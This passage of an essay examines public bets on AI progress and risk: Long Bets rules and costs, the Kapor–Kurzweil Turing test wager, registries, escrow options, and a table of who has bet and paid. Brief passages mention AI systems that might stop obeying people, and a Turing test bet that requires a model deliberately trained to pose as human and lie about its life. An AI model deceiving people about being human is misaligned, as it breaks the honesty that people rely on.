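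Winning the bet would not show that Brynjolfsson was right about AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that AI's effects on jobs and overall productivity have been small so far. They think the recent improvement in productivity probably comes from changes that began before generative AI spread. Brynjolfsson's allies partly agree. One of them, Daniel Rock, credits the improvement to older forms of machine learning and thinks generative AI is too new to show up in the national figures.

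Brynjolfsson has long argued that productivity follows a J-curve after a major invention, stagnating or dipping while companies reorganise and then rising once the changes produce results. That may well be true, but it means a slow start would have been little evidence against him. The bet will settle only how fast productivity grew, so economists will still have to work out why.

### What growth says about danger

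A boom on the scale that MacAskill is betting on could still be bad for many people. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models an extreme scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Output grows by 15% a year, but workers' share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The model covers lost jobs and wages, but not whether people can control the AI systems. The same growth could come from systems that obey people or from systems that are only waiting for a chance to stop obeying.

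Growth is still some evidence about risk, because AI probably has to be powerful to cause either a boom or a catastrophe. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance that AI becomes extremely powerful by 2033 and thinks it would be dangerous in a third of those cases, so the overall chance of danger is 10%. Suppose also that powerful AI leads to 15% growth 60% of the time, whether or not it is dangerous, and that nothing else causes such growth. The chance of danger then rises to 33% if the boom happens and falls to about 5% if it doesn't. A win for MacAskill's side should therefore make this person more worried, even though a boom is equally likely with safe or dangerous powerful AI.

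A win for Moll would be less reassuring to anyone who shares Yudkowsky's view that AI might do little for output before it becomes deadly. Such a person could bet on Moll's side, since he would owe nothing if everyone died. For example, he might put the chance of extinction before any boom at 40%, the chance of a boom with people still alive to settle the bet at 12%, and the chance of neither at 48%. Only the last two cases lead to a payment, and the boom accounts for a fifth of their combined probability. At 4:1 odds he would be indifferent between the two sides, and so would an optimist who put the chance of a boom at 20% and the chance of extinction at zero.

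## Where bets are recorded and who makes losers pay

The five people betting on explosive growth have staked $300,000 between them, and only their honour obliges the losers to pay. Bettors who want more protection can use Long Bets, a website run since 2002 by the Long Now Foundation, an American nonprofit devoted to long-term thinking. According to Business Insider, the site's co-founder Kevin Kelly got the idea from a 1995 bet about the state of the world in 2020.

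### How Long Bets works

Under the rules of Long Bets, a bet starts as a prediction, which the predictor pays $50 to publish under their real name with an argument for why it matters and why it will come true. The prediction must concern something important to society or science and extend at least two years ahead. Anyone may challenge it with a counter-argument. It becomes a bet once the predictor accepts the challenger, the two agree on a stake, and the foundation approves.

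Both sides stake the same amount, at least $200 each, and pay immediately. Because US law restricts private gambling, the stakes are formally donations to the foundation, and only charities can receive the winnings. The foundation invests the money, keeps half of the growth to pay for the service, and leaves the other half in the pot. The foundation decides who won unless both bettors are alive at the deadline and agree on the winner. The pot then goes to the winner's chosen charity, though the foundation warns that it cannot legally guarantee this.

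The loser can't default, because he paid his stake years earlier, but this security is expensive. *Long Bets by Confidence Level* (Kaufman 2019) works through a sceptic's $1,000 bet against someone who expects talking horses within ten years. At a return of 7% a year, the $2,000 pot grows by about $1,934, of which the foundation keeps half, so the winner's charity gets $2,967. If the sceptic had instead put his $1,000 into a donor-advised fund, an account that invests money for later donation, his charity would have received $1,967.

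By betting, he therefore gains $1,000 for his charity if he wins and loses it $1,967 if he doesn't. His break-even probability is 1,967 ÷ 2,967, or 66%, even though the bet is nominally at even odds. If each dollar grows to G dollars by the deadline, the general formula is

break-even probability = G ÷ (1 + G)

At 7%, that is 60% for a six-year bet, 75% for 16 years and 90% for 32 years. Kaufman found it strange that an organisation promoting long-term thinking would penalise long bets so heavily. LessWrong recommends the site for some bets but refers readers to his criticism.

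His calculation assumes that money sent to the opponent's charity is wasted. Suppose instead that the sceptic thinks the opponent's charity does half as much good per dollar as his own. If his opponent would otherwise have spent her $1,000 on a holiday, he needs only a 33% chance of winning, because the bet brings new money to charity whoever wins. If she would have invested and donated it anyway, he needs 99%, because the bet mostly moves money between two decent charities while the foundation takes its share. Many of the site's users probably care more about publicity than about either figure.

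### Why even odds suit few disagreements about AI

Long Bets allows only 1:1 odds because, according to its rules, "odds-making is for gamblers" and a win-or-lose result forces people to write clear terms. The second reason supports banning partial wins, but not banning other odds. The growth bet, for example, has 4:1 odds and terms that are about as clear as terms can be.

Both sides can expect to gain from a ten-year bet on the site only if one thinks the event is more than 66% likely and the other thinks it is less than 34% likely. Few of the disagreements described so far are that wide. Christiano and Yudkowsky, for example, would both have bet against an Olympiad gold medal at even odds. The site would also have rejected Brundage's offer to Marcus.

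People can sometimes get round this by changing the event. Someone who thinks growth of 15% a year has a 25% chance might think growth of 5% has a 70% chance, and could bet on that at even odds, but the bet would then be about an ordinary boom. Much of the argument about AI risk is about whether a disaster has a 1% chance or a 20% chance, and people with either view would take the same side of an even bet on the disaster itself.

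Long Bets is also useless for prepaid bets on extinction, because the foundation locks up both stakes until the deadline.

### Kapor against Kurzweil

In the site's first bet, made in 2002, Mitchell Kapor predicted that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Ray Kurzweil challenged him. In this test, judges exchange text messages with people and a computer and try to tell which is which. The $20,000 in stakes will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. By Kaufman's method, each man should have been at least 86% sure of winning a 27-year bet.

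Turing left most of the details open, so the two men needed several pages of rules, which Kurzweil published in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002). A committee of three runs the test. Each bettor or his representative takes one seat, and those two choose the third member. If they can't agree, the foundation chooses. The committee appoints three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know. Each judge interviews the computer and each foil for two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews. The foils and the computer may invent their life stories.

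To pass, the computer must then convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges also rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must also be at least as high as those of two of the three foils. A session includes at least three such trials, but the rules do not specify how many the computer must pass, so the committee will have to decide.

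Existing experiments are much easier than this. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), people chatted with a person and a machine for five minutes and then said which was the person. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona, but it did not pass reliably without those instructions. In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025), people could take longer, and only one participant mistook the older GPT-4 for a human. Neither result is much evidence of what the best models of late 2026 could do in two hours.

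Forecasters favour Kurzweil. Barnett (2020) wrote a Metaculus question about the bet, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, on which 525 people together gave Kurzweil an 85% chance in October 2025. Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* stood at 60% in July 2025. On a separate Metaculus question, about a "long, informed, adversarial" test, the median date was May 2029, which implies only slightly more than an even chance of an AI passing before 2030.

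Even a capable AI might not meet the bet's terms. AI companies train their models to be honest and to say that they are AI, but the bet requires a machine that will pretend to be human for hours and lie about its childhood. A trader commenting on Manifold's *AGI When?* thought nobody would ever train an AI to deceive people that well, so Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the terms. The trader also pointed out that either man could concede, Kurzweil because no such machine existed or Kapor because he had become convinced that one could exist.

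This obstacle is smaller than it sounds. The rules let Kurzweil choose the computer, and anyone can retrain an open-weight model to play a person. A persona prompt alone made a large difference to GPT-4.5's performance. But the best models are not open, and somebody has to care enough to do the work. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) notes that researchers largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago. Marcus and Brundage avoided this problem by betting on whether each task is feasible, while Kapor and Kurzweil's bet requires a machine that has passed the test.

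*How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil disagreed when supporters of a chatbot called Eugene Goostman said it had passed, and that he predicted a long period of dubious claims. *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reports that two language models passed, but the bet remains open.

Long Bets publishes both sides' reasoning, so readers can judge the arguments as well as the result. In *Bet 1*, Kapor argued that most human knowledge comes from having a body and never gets written down, so a machine that learned from books would fail to pass as a person. Kurzweil expected scientists to scan the brain and copy its methods. Language models learned mainly from text, which Kapor thought would fail, and their makers did not need the brain scans Kurzweil was counting on. Kurzweil may well win because he was right about the date, even though he was wrong about much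 of the method.

### Lists, threads and forecasting sites

Most of the AI bets in the previous sections are not in any official register. The bettors announced them in blog posts or forum threads, which anyone checking a bet has to find. It also isn't always obvious what counts as a bet. *Use of “I’d bet” on the EA Forum is mostly metaphorical* (2023) argues that people who write “I’d bet” on the forum usually aren't offering one.

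LessWrong once tried to keep a central list of members' bets, the *Bets Registry*, which sorts them by the year in which they will be decided. In one, Yudkowsky bet $25 that in 2014 a standard physics reference would contain no conclusive evidence for the Higgs boson. The entry records that he was wrong, but not whether he paid. For a $50 bet about terrorism in 2010, the registry gives only a link to the discussion. Hanson and Joshua Fox have a $3,000 bet, tied to the S&P 500 share index, on whether the machine intelligences that come to dominate computing will be copies of human brains or AI built from scratch.

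The oddest entry is a bet Yudkowsky made with a user called MixedNuts, five years before his bet with Caplan, on whether the Earth will still exist in roughly its present form in 2112. It sets $100 in 2012 against $200, adjusted for inflation, in 2112, an implied interest rate of 0.7% a year. Neither bettor is likely to be alive to settle it. The registry's editors, gwern, Yudkowsky and colleagues, last updated it in May 2022, so it omits nearly all the AI bets that people now argue about.

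The EA Forum's *Betting* page is more current, with new posts still appearing in late 2025. It collects posts tagged as being about bets, including Grilo's with Colbourn and Manheim. A forum post preserves the terms and the argument in the comments, where the bettors often clarify what they meant, but it includes the outcome only if someone comes back to add it.

Personal lists depend on their owners' honesty. Caplan moved his inventory to a public wiki, which he edits himself as bets begin and end, according to Econlib. Nintil's *A list of all my bets* includes a $100 bet, made with Brundage in 2017, that no program would beat professional players of the video game StarCraft in 2018. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professionals, but perhaps only because it could issue commands faster than a human can. The bettors had assumed a fair match without defining one. The list gives the result as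 "Unclear", whereas a record of only wins and losses would have had to omit the bet or misreport it.

Some tools make small bets easier. With Biatob, a writer who is 60% sure of a claim can put a link beside it offering to risk up to $50 at those odds. A reader who disagrees might stake $20 against the writer's $30. The site emails the writer at the deadline, and the two settle privately. Because Biatob holds no money, it is suitable only for bets between people who trust each other. Its links are also hard to find unless the writer publishes them. Fatebook involves no money and keeps a running score of its users' forecasts, which are private by default. In a review of *Introducing Fatebook*, a regular user wrote that using the tool had become as much of a reflex as using Google Search.

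Metaculus and Manifold, both active, keep the fullest records. They preserve each question's wording, changes in its probability, the comments, and the final decision. Those details are easy to lose when somebody else compiles the list. For example, *2025 in AI predictions* quoted a forecaster who expected a new kind of small language model "within 6 months". He replied that the deadline was February 2026 and had not yet passed, and that he had given the prediction a probability of about 75%.

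However, better record-keeping may not lead to more bets. From 2018, a column in *AI Magazine* invited researchers to make scientific bets about AI and offered to help them write the terms. After three years, *Betting on bets*, by the column's editors Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker, reported "universal approval" of the idea but only three published bets, all of which took "arm twisting". Ten predictions by Eric Horvitz, a leading AI researcher, had attracted no challengers.

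Welty and colleagues suggested that researchers dislike a 50% chance of being publicly wrong, get little professional credit for a bet, and have no training in finding real disagreements. Those who took part spent months on each bet, and the work often changed what they disagreed about and sometimes what they believed. This is good evidence for Tabarrok's view that agreeing on terms makes people more precise. It also fits badly with Caplan's view of people who decline to bet, because most of the researchers approved of betting but still did not take part.

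### Deciding who won and collecting the money

Every bet needs a way to decide the winner and a way to get the loser to pay. An arrangement that provides one may not provide the other.

| Arrangement | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A third party holds both stakes | Kapor–Kurzweil | Fees and lost returns; the holder could close or misjudge the result |
| One side pays in advance | Caplan–Yudkowsky | Only the side that receives the money is protected |
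| An agreed panel decides | Marcus–Brundage | The bettors may not agree on members, and the loser can still refuse to pay |
| One bettor decides | Litt–Besiroglu | The judge has a stake in the answer |
| Honour alone | MacAskill–Moll | The loser may refuse, disappear, die or run out of money |

Relying on honour is risky, but often less costly than the alternatives. Someone who makes an even bet on trust, with an opponent who will pay with probability h, needs a 1 ÷ (1 + h) chance of winning to break even. For a ten-year bet on Long Bets, the figure is 66%. Someone who cares only about expected money should therefore prefer a handshake unless he thinks the chance that his opponent won't pay is at least about 49%. This calculation leaves out the foundation's other services, which are reviewing the terms and settling disputes.

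Kaufman has tried several of these methods. One of his bets is on whether, by 2027, a driverless car will take him from his father's house to a hall in Concord, Massachusetts. In *Long Term Bets* (2019), he explains that he usually confirms a bet by email. When he trusts the other person less, or the stakes are larger, they both pay into a joint investment account. He reserves Long Bets for when trust is very low, because over 30 years Long Bets' share comes to about 41% of the money. He suggested a cheaper option, in which a trusted friend invests both stakes and gives everything to the winner's charity. That would bring the break-even probability back to 50%, but the friend would have to live and remain trustworthy until the bet ends.

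Mouth.is, which *A website to create bets with strangers* introduced in July 2025, is a newer service meant to work without the friend. Both sides lock their stakes in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar, and an arbiter awards them to the winner for a flat $5 fee. The arbiter never has full control of the money, so he can't steal it, and the founders hope that regulators will therefore leave him alone. For the first few years the founders are the only arbiters. They usually read ambiguous terms in favour of the person who accepted the bet, which gives whoever writes the terms a good reason to be clear. They cancel any bet with a deadline after 2028, which excludes Litt's bet and the one on explosive growth.

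No form of escrow helps if the terms are bad. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reports that traders on prediction markets now call someone a "rulescuck" if he predicted events correctly but lost on a technicality. A panel can prevent some of these losses, and so can a bettor who acts as judge and promises to lean towards his opponent, as Litt did. An arbiter who earns $5 and knows nothing about the argument will probably stick to the wording.

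Legal worries also keep stakes small. *Invitation for bets*, still open to takers in July 2026, offers bets against large-scale automation by AI, but only for nominal sums that go to charity, because the practical and legal problems are otherwise too great.

### Scores instead of stakes

People who publish probabilities don't need escrow, an opponent or a lawyer. Scoring those probabilities also works when two people disagree but would take the same side of an even-odds bet. If Paula puts an event at 10% and Quentin at 20%, they can record their figures and compare squared errors afterwards.

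They would learn very little from one question. If Quentin is right that the chance is 20%, he scores better only when the event happens, so Paula beats him four times out of five. Over 38 such independent questions, Quentin would come out ahead about 80% of the time. Scoring therefore requires many questions, but answering 38 questions is far easier than negotiating 38 bets.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored that number. In 2022 the institute had asked 169 people, including experts on AI and other dangers and "superforecasters" with excellent records, about short-term events and long-term risks to humanity. By mid-2025, 38 of the short-term questions had answers, and the experts and superforecasters had done about equally well. Everyone chose from the same set of questions, so nobody could build a record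 by seeking out weak opponents. But the questions about extinction can't be scored, just as they can't be bet on, and accuracy over three years is only indirect evidence of accuracy on them.

Scored forecasts can still involve money. Metaculus ran a student tournament in late 2025 with $7,000 in prizes for accuracy and $3,000 for useful comments. Entrants could win money but not lose it. Judging by the football markets, having no money at risk makes little difference to accuracy.

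Having a named challenger may make more difference to who takes part. Forecasting sites attract people who enjoy forecasting, and a commentator who has called something certain can ignore a site more easily than a challenger. The challenger can also press for terms that match the original claim, whereas a question on Metaculus may test something the commentator never said. A forecaster entering a probability alone also misses the argument over wording with someone who disagrees, which is when the *AI Magazine* bettors changed their minds.

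Christiano and Yudkowsky had that argument without staking any money, so neither of them had to worry about whether the other would pay.

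## How often prominent figures in the AI risk debate have bet and paid

Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet is one of about two dozen AI bets with known stakes. These bets give a rough idea of how many well-known people follow the norm and whether losers pay.

The count starts with 15 people. Eight have warned that AI could be catastrophic: Yudkowsky, Christiano, Karnofsky, MacAskill, Nate Soares (who heads the research institute Yudkowsky founded), Daniel Kokotajlo (lead author of *AI 2027*), and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Four doubt either the danger or the speed of progress: Hanson, Marcus, and the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Arvind Narayanan. The other three run AI companies: Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

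A bet counts if somebody accepted it, it concerns AI or its effects, and the stakes are at least roughly known. The table also includes less famous bettors because they provide more evidence about whether losers pay. The search did not cover Soares, Hinton, Bengio, LeCun, Narayanan, Altman or Amodei by name, so their absence from the table is not evidence that they have never bet.

A bet can go through five stages: one person offers it, another accepts, one of them wins under the terms, the loser concedes, and the loser pays. The order varies. Barnett conceded before any of his milestones had clearly been reached, and in a prepaid bet some of the money is paid at the start. The table lists stakes in the same order as the names.

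| Bettors | Made | Stakes | Status in late 2026 | Evidence of payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kapor, Kurzweil | 2002 | $10,000 : $10,000 | Open to 2029 | Long Bets takes both stakes at the start |
| Hanson, Chris Hallquist | 2014 | $1,200 : $100 | Hanson says he won | Hanson says he cannot find Hallquist |
| Hanson, @harryh | 2014 | $50 at 20:1 | Outcome not reported | None found |
| Yudkowsky, unnamed (AlphaGo) | 2016 | Several thousand dollars | Yudkowsky lost | His own account |
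| Caplan, Yudkowsky | 2017 | $100 now : $200 later | Open to 2030 | Caplan says he sent $100 |
| Brundage, Nintil's author | 2017 | $100 | "Unclear" | None found |
| Hanson, Joshua Fox | By 2022 | $3,000 | Open | Not due |
| Christiano, Yudkowsky | 2022 | No money | Yudkowsky won | Nothing owed |
| Barnett and Besiroglu, Tomás B. | 2022 | $500 : $500 | Conceded in 2023 | Reported as paid |
| Barnett and Besiroglu, Helm-Burger | 2022 | $500 : $1,500 | Conceded in 2023 | Reported as paid |
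| Vitor, Alexander | 2022 | $100 : $100 | Vitor conceded in 2025 | None found |
| Caplan, Barnett (exams) | 2023 | $500 : $500 | Open to 2029 | Barnett paid in advance |
| Barnett, Ted Sanders | 2023 | $1,000 : $4,000, in shares | Open to 2043 | Not due |
| Barnett, Caplan (growth) | 2023 or later | Similar to Sanders's bet | Open to 2043 | Not due |
| Grilo, Colbourn | 2024 | €10,000 now : €20,000 later | Open to end of 2027 | Grilo sent €10,000 |
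| Marcus, Brundage | 2024 | $2,000 : $20,000 | Open to end of 2027 | Not due |
| Kokotajlo, unnamed | By January 2025 | About $1,000 in several bets | Due in 2027 and 2030 | His own account |
| Litt, Besiroglu | 2025 | $750 : $250 | Litt conceded in 2026 | None found |
| Grilo, Manheim | 2025 | $2,000 : $1,000 | Open to end of 2027 | Not due |
| Ellen, Abramovitch | 2025 | $5,000 : $25,000 | Ellen has effectively lost | Abramovitch asked for payment; none found |
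| Karnofsky, Caplan | Undated | $1,000 : $5,000 | Open to 2044 | Not due |
| Caplan, Colbourn | 2026 | $250 now : $500 later | Open to 2030 | Caplan says he paid $250 |
| MacAskill, Moll | 2026 | $10,000 : $40,000 | Open to end of 2033 | Not due |
| Albanie, Ho | 2026 | $25,000 : $100,000 | Open to end of 2033 | Not due |
| Cohen, Ho | 2026 | $25,000 : $100,000 | Open to end of 2033 | Not due |

Seven of the 15 appear in the table: Yudkowsky, Christiano, Karnofsky, MacAskill, Kokotajlo, Hanson and Marcus. All of them except Christiano have staked money.

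### Conceding and paying

Eight of the 25 entries have a clear loser, and in seven of those the loser owed money. Yudkowsky says he lost money in a bet on AlphaGo, and Barnett and Besiroglu reportedly paid both of their opponents. Vitor and Litt conceded, and Abramovitch asked Ellen to pay, but no evidence was found that Vitor, Litt or Ellen paid. Hallquist apparently has not paid.

The public often sees only the concession. Barnett and Besiroglu noted each man's concession at the top of their original offer but added nothing about the money, understandably, since other people can learn much more from a change of mind than from a transfer of $500.

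Under the terms Caplan published for his bet with Karnofsky, the loser must both pay and concede publicly within three months of a clear result. If either man dies or becomes incapacitated first, nobody owes anything, but a substitute judge will still name the winner.

Prepaid bets are better documented because the optimist usually announces the upfront payment, as Caplan did on Econlib in 2017. But these announcements show only that the optimists have paid, since none of the pessimists' debts listed with them is due yet.

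### Hanson's missing $100

The one report of an unpaid AI bet comes from Hanson. In *AI Boom Bet Offers* (2014), he challenged people who thought computers would soon take over many more jobs. He reasoned that this would require a lot of hardware, so he offered 20:1 odds that computers and electronics would not rise from about 1.6% of the US economy to more than 5% by 2025. The Twitter user @harryh accepted for $50. Hanson also bet Chris Hallquist $1,200 against $100 that workers' share of national income, which had fallen to 58%, would not drop below 40% by 2025.

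On January 1, 2025, Hanson added that he had won but that Hallquist was "nowhere to be found". This is only Hanson's account, and being unable to reach Hallquist after ten years is different from Hallquist refusing to pay. Hanson did not say what happened to the $50 bet. No AI bet turned up in which the loser openly refused to pay.

Hanson lost only $100, but unreliable opponents are a bigger problem for people who give long odds. If he was 95% sure of winning and Hallquist was certain to pay, Hanson's expected gain was 0.95 × $100 − 0.05 × $1,200 = $35. He would have expected to lose money if Hallquist's chance of paying was below 60 ÷ 95, or about 63%. Had they bet $100 each at even odds, he would have expected to gain if that chance was above about 5%. Caplan thinks very confident people should offer long odds, which makes it especially important that they can find their opponents again.

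Of the four debts whose outcome is known, only Hallquist's went unpaid. The true default rate is probably lower than one in four, because winners have more reason to mention a debt that wasn't paid than one that was.

### Marcus's offers to Musk

The largest offers never became bets. At the end of May 2022, Musk predicted on Twitter that AGI would arrive by 2029. Marcus replied the next day with an open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* (2022), in which he offered to bet $100,000 and listed five things he thought AI would be unable to do in 2029. Musk would win if AI could do at least three. Marcus's later bet with Brundage included four of the five, on films, novels, bug-free code and mathematical proofs. The fifth was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen.

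The *Fortune* article *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022) describes what happened next. Vivek Wadhwa, who writes about technology, matched the $100,000, and within hours other experts had raised the total to $500,000. Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet on Long Bets, which also hosts Kapor and Kurzweil's. Musk did not answer. Wadhwa and Marcus wrote that he should take the bet if he believed what he said, and otherwise admit that his forecasts were just hunches.

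A third possibility is that Musk may not have thought AGI by 2029 was more likely than not, in which case a bet at even odds would not have been attractive to him. Accounts of his prediction differ. Wadhwa and Marcus wrote that he thought AGI would "most likely" arrive by then, but according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (2022), he thought it "might".

Musk might well have won the bet. AI can probably already pass the tests on films and novels, and very probably the one on proofs, with three years left before the deadline. In June 2024 Marcus added that a single system must pass all three, which he described as a clarification. If Musk had accepted in 2022, the two men could now be arguing about whether that condition was part of the original bet. Even with the condition, Marcus would be at risk of losing, because one general-purpose model can now attempt all three tests.

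In April 2024 Musk guessed that AI would "probably" be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet him $1 million that it would not, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake to $10 million, as Marcus reported in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*. Musk again said nothing, and his staff did not reply when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about the offer. A reader set up a prediction market on whether Musk would accept, and 93% of participants, including Marcus, thought he would not.

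In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus admitted that he would not have taken Musk's side either, because he and Hankejh could win by finding a single intellectual task that the best humans still did better than AI. The terms were lopsided only because Musk's claim was so strong. Musk could have satisfied Caplan's oath by softening the claim.

Instead he kept making similar claims. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes him as saying that digital superintelligence might arrive that year and, if not, "next year for sure". On August 31, 2026, he wrote that AI would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus says he offered another $1 million and again got no response.

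This fits much of the earlier description of a refusal that should count against someone, because Musk has repeated a strong claim, sometimes with near-certainty, and has not publicly proposed terms of his own. But famous people get many challenges, and Musk has put billions of dollars into AI, which Cowen would already count as a bet. Those investments could pay off without AI becoming superhuman at everything, so they are weak evidence that he believes the dates he predicts.

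The $500,000 stake was also too small to matter to Musk, who was worth roughly $200 billion in 2022. It was to him what 25 cents is to someone with $100,000. Marcus believes that Musk's predictions help to raise his companies' share prices. If a prediction raised Musk's fortune by even 0.1%, he would gain $200 million, or 400 times what he could have lost on the bet. Tabarrok's tax on bullshit would have to be far higher to change what someone in his position says.

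### Grilo's search for worried opponents

After his bet with Colbourn, Grilo looked for more opponents who were worried about AI. He offered to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines, including in the EA Forum discussion of *AI 2027*. He also wrote to some prominent people, whom he did not name, but reported no success. He thought the most likely explanation was that people did not really believe in short timelines.

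Grilo's exchange with Kokotajlo in January 2025 suggests other explanations. Kokotajlo had given 2031 as his median date for humanity using 1,000 times as much energy as in 2023. Grilo assumed a constant growth rate, calculated that energy use should reach about 32 times its 2023 level by 2027, and offered an even bet of €10,000 on that figure. But Kokotajlo expected almost all the growth to come after AI had built a robot economy, and his forecast for 2027 was the same as Grilo's. Like Christiano and Yudkowsky, they disagreed about the eventual outcome but had no earlier disagreement to bet on.

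Grilo then proposed an even bet on whether superintelligence would arrive by the end of 2028, close to Kokotajlo's median date. Kokotajlo objected that if it did, money would be worth far less to him by then, perhaps by orders of magnitude, because the important decisions about AI would already have been made. He compared it to winning $10,000 just as the government announces a nuclear war. If a dollar after superintelligence were worth a tenth of a dollar before it, he would need a 91% chance of winning to break even. If it were worth a hundredth, he would need 99%.

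Grilo offered to move the deadline later until Kokotajlo was that confident. They also discussed a prepaid bet, but Kokotajlo said he would do better with an ordinary loan, and Grilo agreed after working through the numbers. Grilo later argued that a pessimist should take the cheap loans first and then bet, which is correct but matters only to someone who has run out of cheaper credit.

Kokotajlo had already made several prepaid bets, worth about $1,000 in total. He said the bets were not rational and that he made them only to prove he was serious. Because of his expectations about AI, he had also kept his family's student debt and financed a car over as long a period as possible. Caplan expects sincere pessimists to borrow in this way, but on a larger scale.

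Other readers wanted different terms. One would not take $10,000 now and repay $20,000 if the world survived, but said he would start to consider it if he had to repay only $15,000. Another, Ryan, offered instead to take $50,000 from Grilo immediately and repay $75,000 if AI could not do the work of a typical senior software engineer by 2031.

Grilo turned this down. The sum was a large part of his savings, and he expected AI to automate most software engineering by then anyway. He doubted only that this would cause explosive growth. He also thought shares might return about 10% a year. At that rate his $50,000 would grow to about $84,000, so investing it would have been better than the bet even if he was sure to win. An observer who applied Grilo's reasoning about other people to his refusal might have concluded that he did not believe in long timelines.

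Grilo found one more taker, David Manheim, and announced their unemployment bet in *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 kUSD* (2025). Manheim commented that the odds were close to fair by his own estimate and that he was betting mostly to put his pessimism on record. One reader objected that bets are informative only when both sides expect a substantial gain. Another reader declined to stake $4,000 against Grilo's $12,000 on short timelines, though he thought the odds were slightly in his own favour. He expected financial options to pay better on something so unlikely, and suggested Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors, as an opponent. Grilo asked Lifland in the same discussion but apparently got no answer.

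### Small stakes and missing names

The most prominent people have generally not made the largest bets. Among the seven, MacAskill has the most at stake in a single bet, $10,000, while Ho, who is not one of the seven, is risking $200,000 across two bets. Marcus offered to bet Musk $1 million but has only $2,000 at stake against Brundage. Alexander won $100 from Vitor.

Alexander was willing to bet more. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446*, he reported winning $250,000 on the origins of COVID. Nobody could be sure of settling that question within two years, so the bet was on whether new evidence would move superforecasters towards the theory that the virus leaked from a laboratory, and it did not. People could bet on AI risk in the same way, though they would be betting on what forecasters will think of the danger.

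Barnett and Sanders have a small bet that runs for 20 years. According to Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, Barnett wins if world output or energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by more than 30% in any year before 2043. The loser pays in shares of a stock index fund. Sanders would owe $4,000 worth at July 2023 prices, and Barnett would owe $1,000 worth. Because the stakes are shares, neither man gives up investment returns while he waits, whereas on Long Bets he would. If AI causes a boom, Barnett's winnings will probably be worth much more than $4,000.

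Many prominent people make predictions specific enough to bet on. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five of its 12 forecasts by August 2026 and counted four as misses, one each by Hinton, Amodei, Musk and Altman. Altman's was that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The site picks the loudest predictions, so this is poor evidence of how accurate these people usually are. But since an outsider could grade these forecasts, a critic could have offered to bet on them.

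The table doesn't show how many critics did. Private bets leave no public record, and people seldom publish offers that nobody accepts. Marcus publicised his offer because he wanted to embarrass Musk, and Grilo's private messages are known only because he mentioned them in a comment. Company leaders may also have legal or reputational reasons to ignore a challenge.

### Whether one side bets more

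The table includes at least five of the eight worried people, two of the four sceptics and none of the three company leaders. The search did not cover seven of these people by name, and all the others except Musk have bet. This overstates how common betting is, because these people's bets are easy to find on the forums and blogs where bettors gather.

Whether prominent figures bet seems to depend more on their community than on their opinions. Of the seven bettors, Hanson and all five worried bettors have close ties to the rationalists or effective altruists, and only Marcus comes from outside these circles. Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Narayanan come from academic computer science, where *AI Magazine* struggled to get anyone to bet. But they are also among the people the search missed, so this pattern could partly reflect where the search was done.

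Sceptics seem to offer more of the bets. Hanson, Marcus, Grilo, Moll, and Barnett and Besiroglu all issued public challenges, while Colbourn is one of the few worried people who looked for an opponent. This is only weak evidence that sceptics are more sincere, because people who expect to spend their winnings in an ordinary world have more to gain from offering a bet.

Four sceptics, Barnett, Besiroglu, Vitor and Litt, have also lost bets and conceded, three of them early. People worried about AI risk have had fewer chances to show that they honour the norm after losing, since most of their bets last until at least the end of 2027. Some of Kokotajlo's prepaid bets fall due that year, and Colbourn's repayment to Grilo would follow in January 2028.
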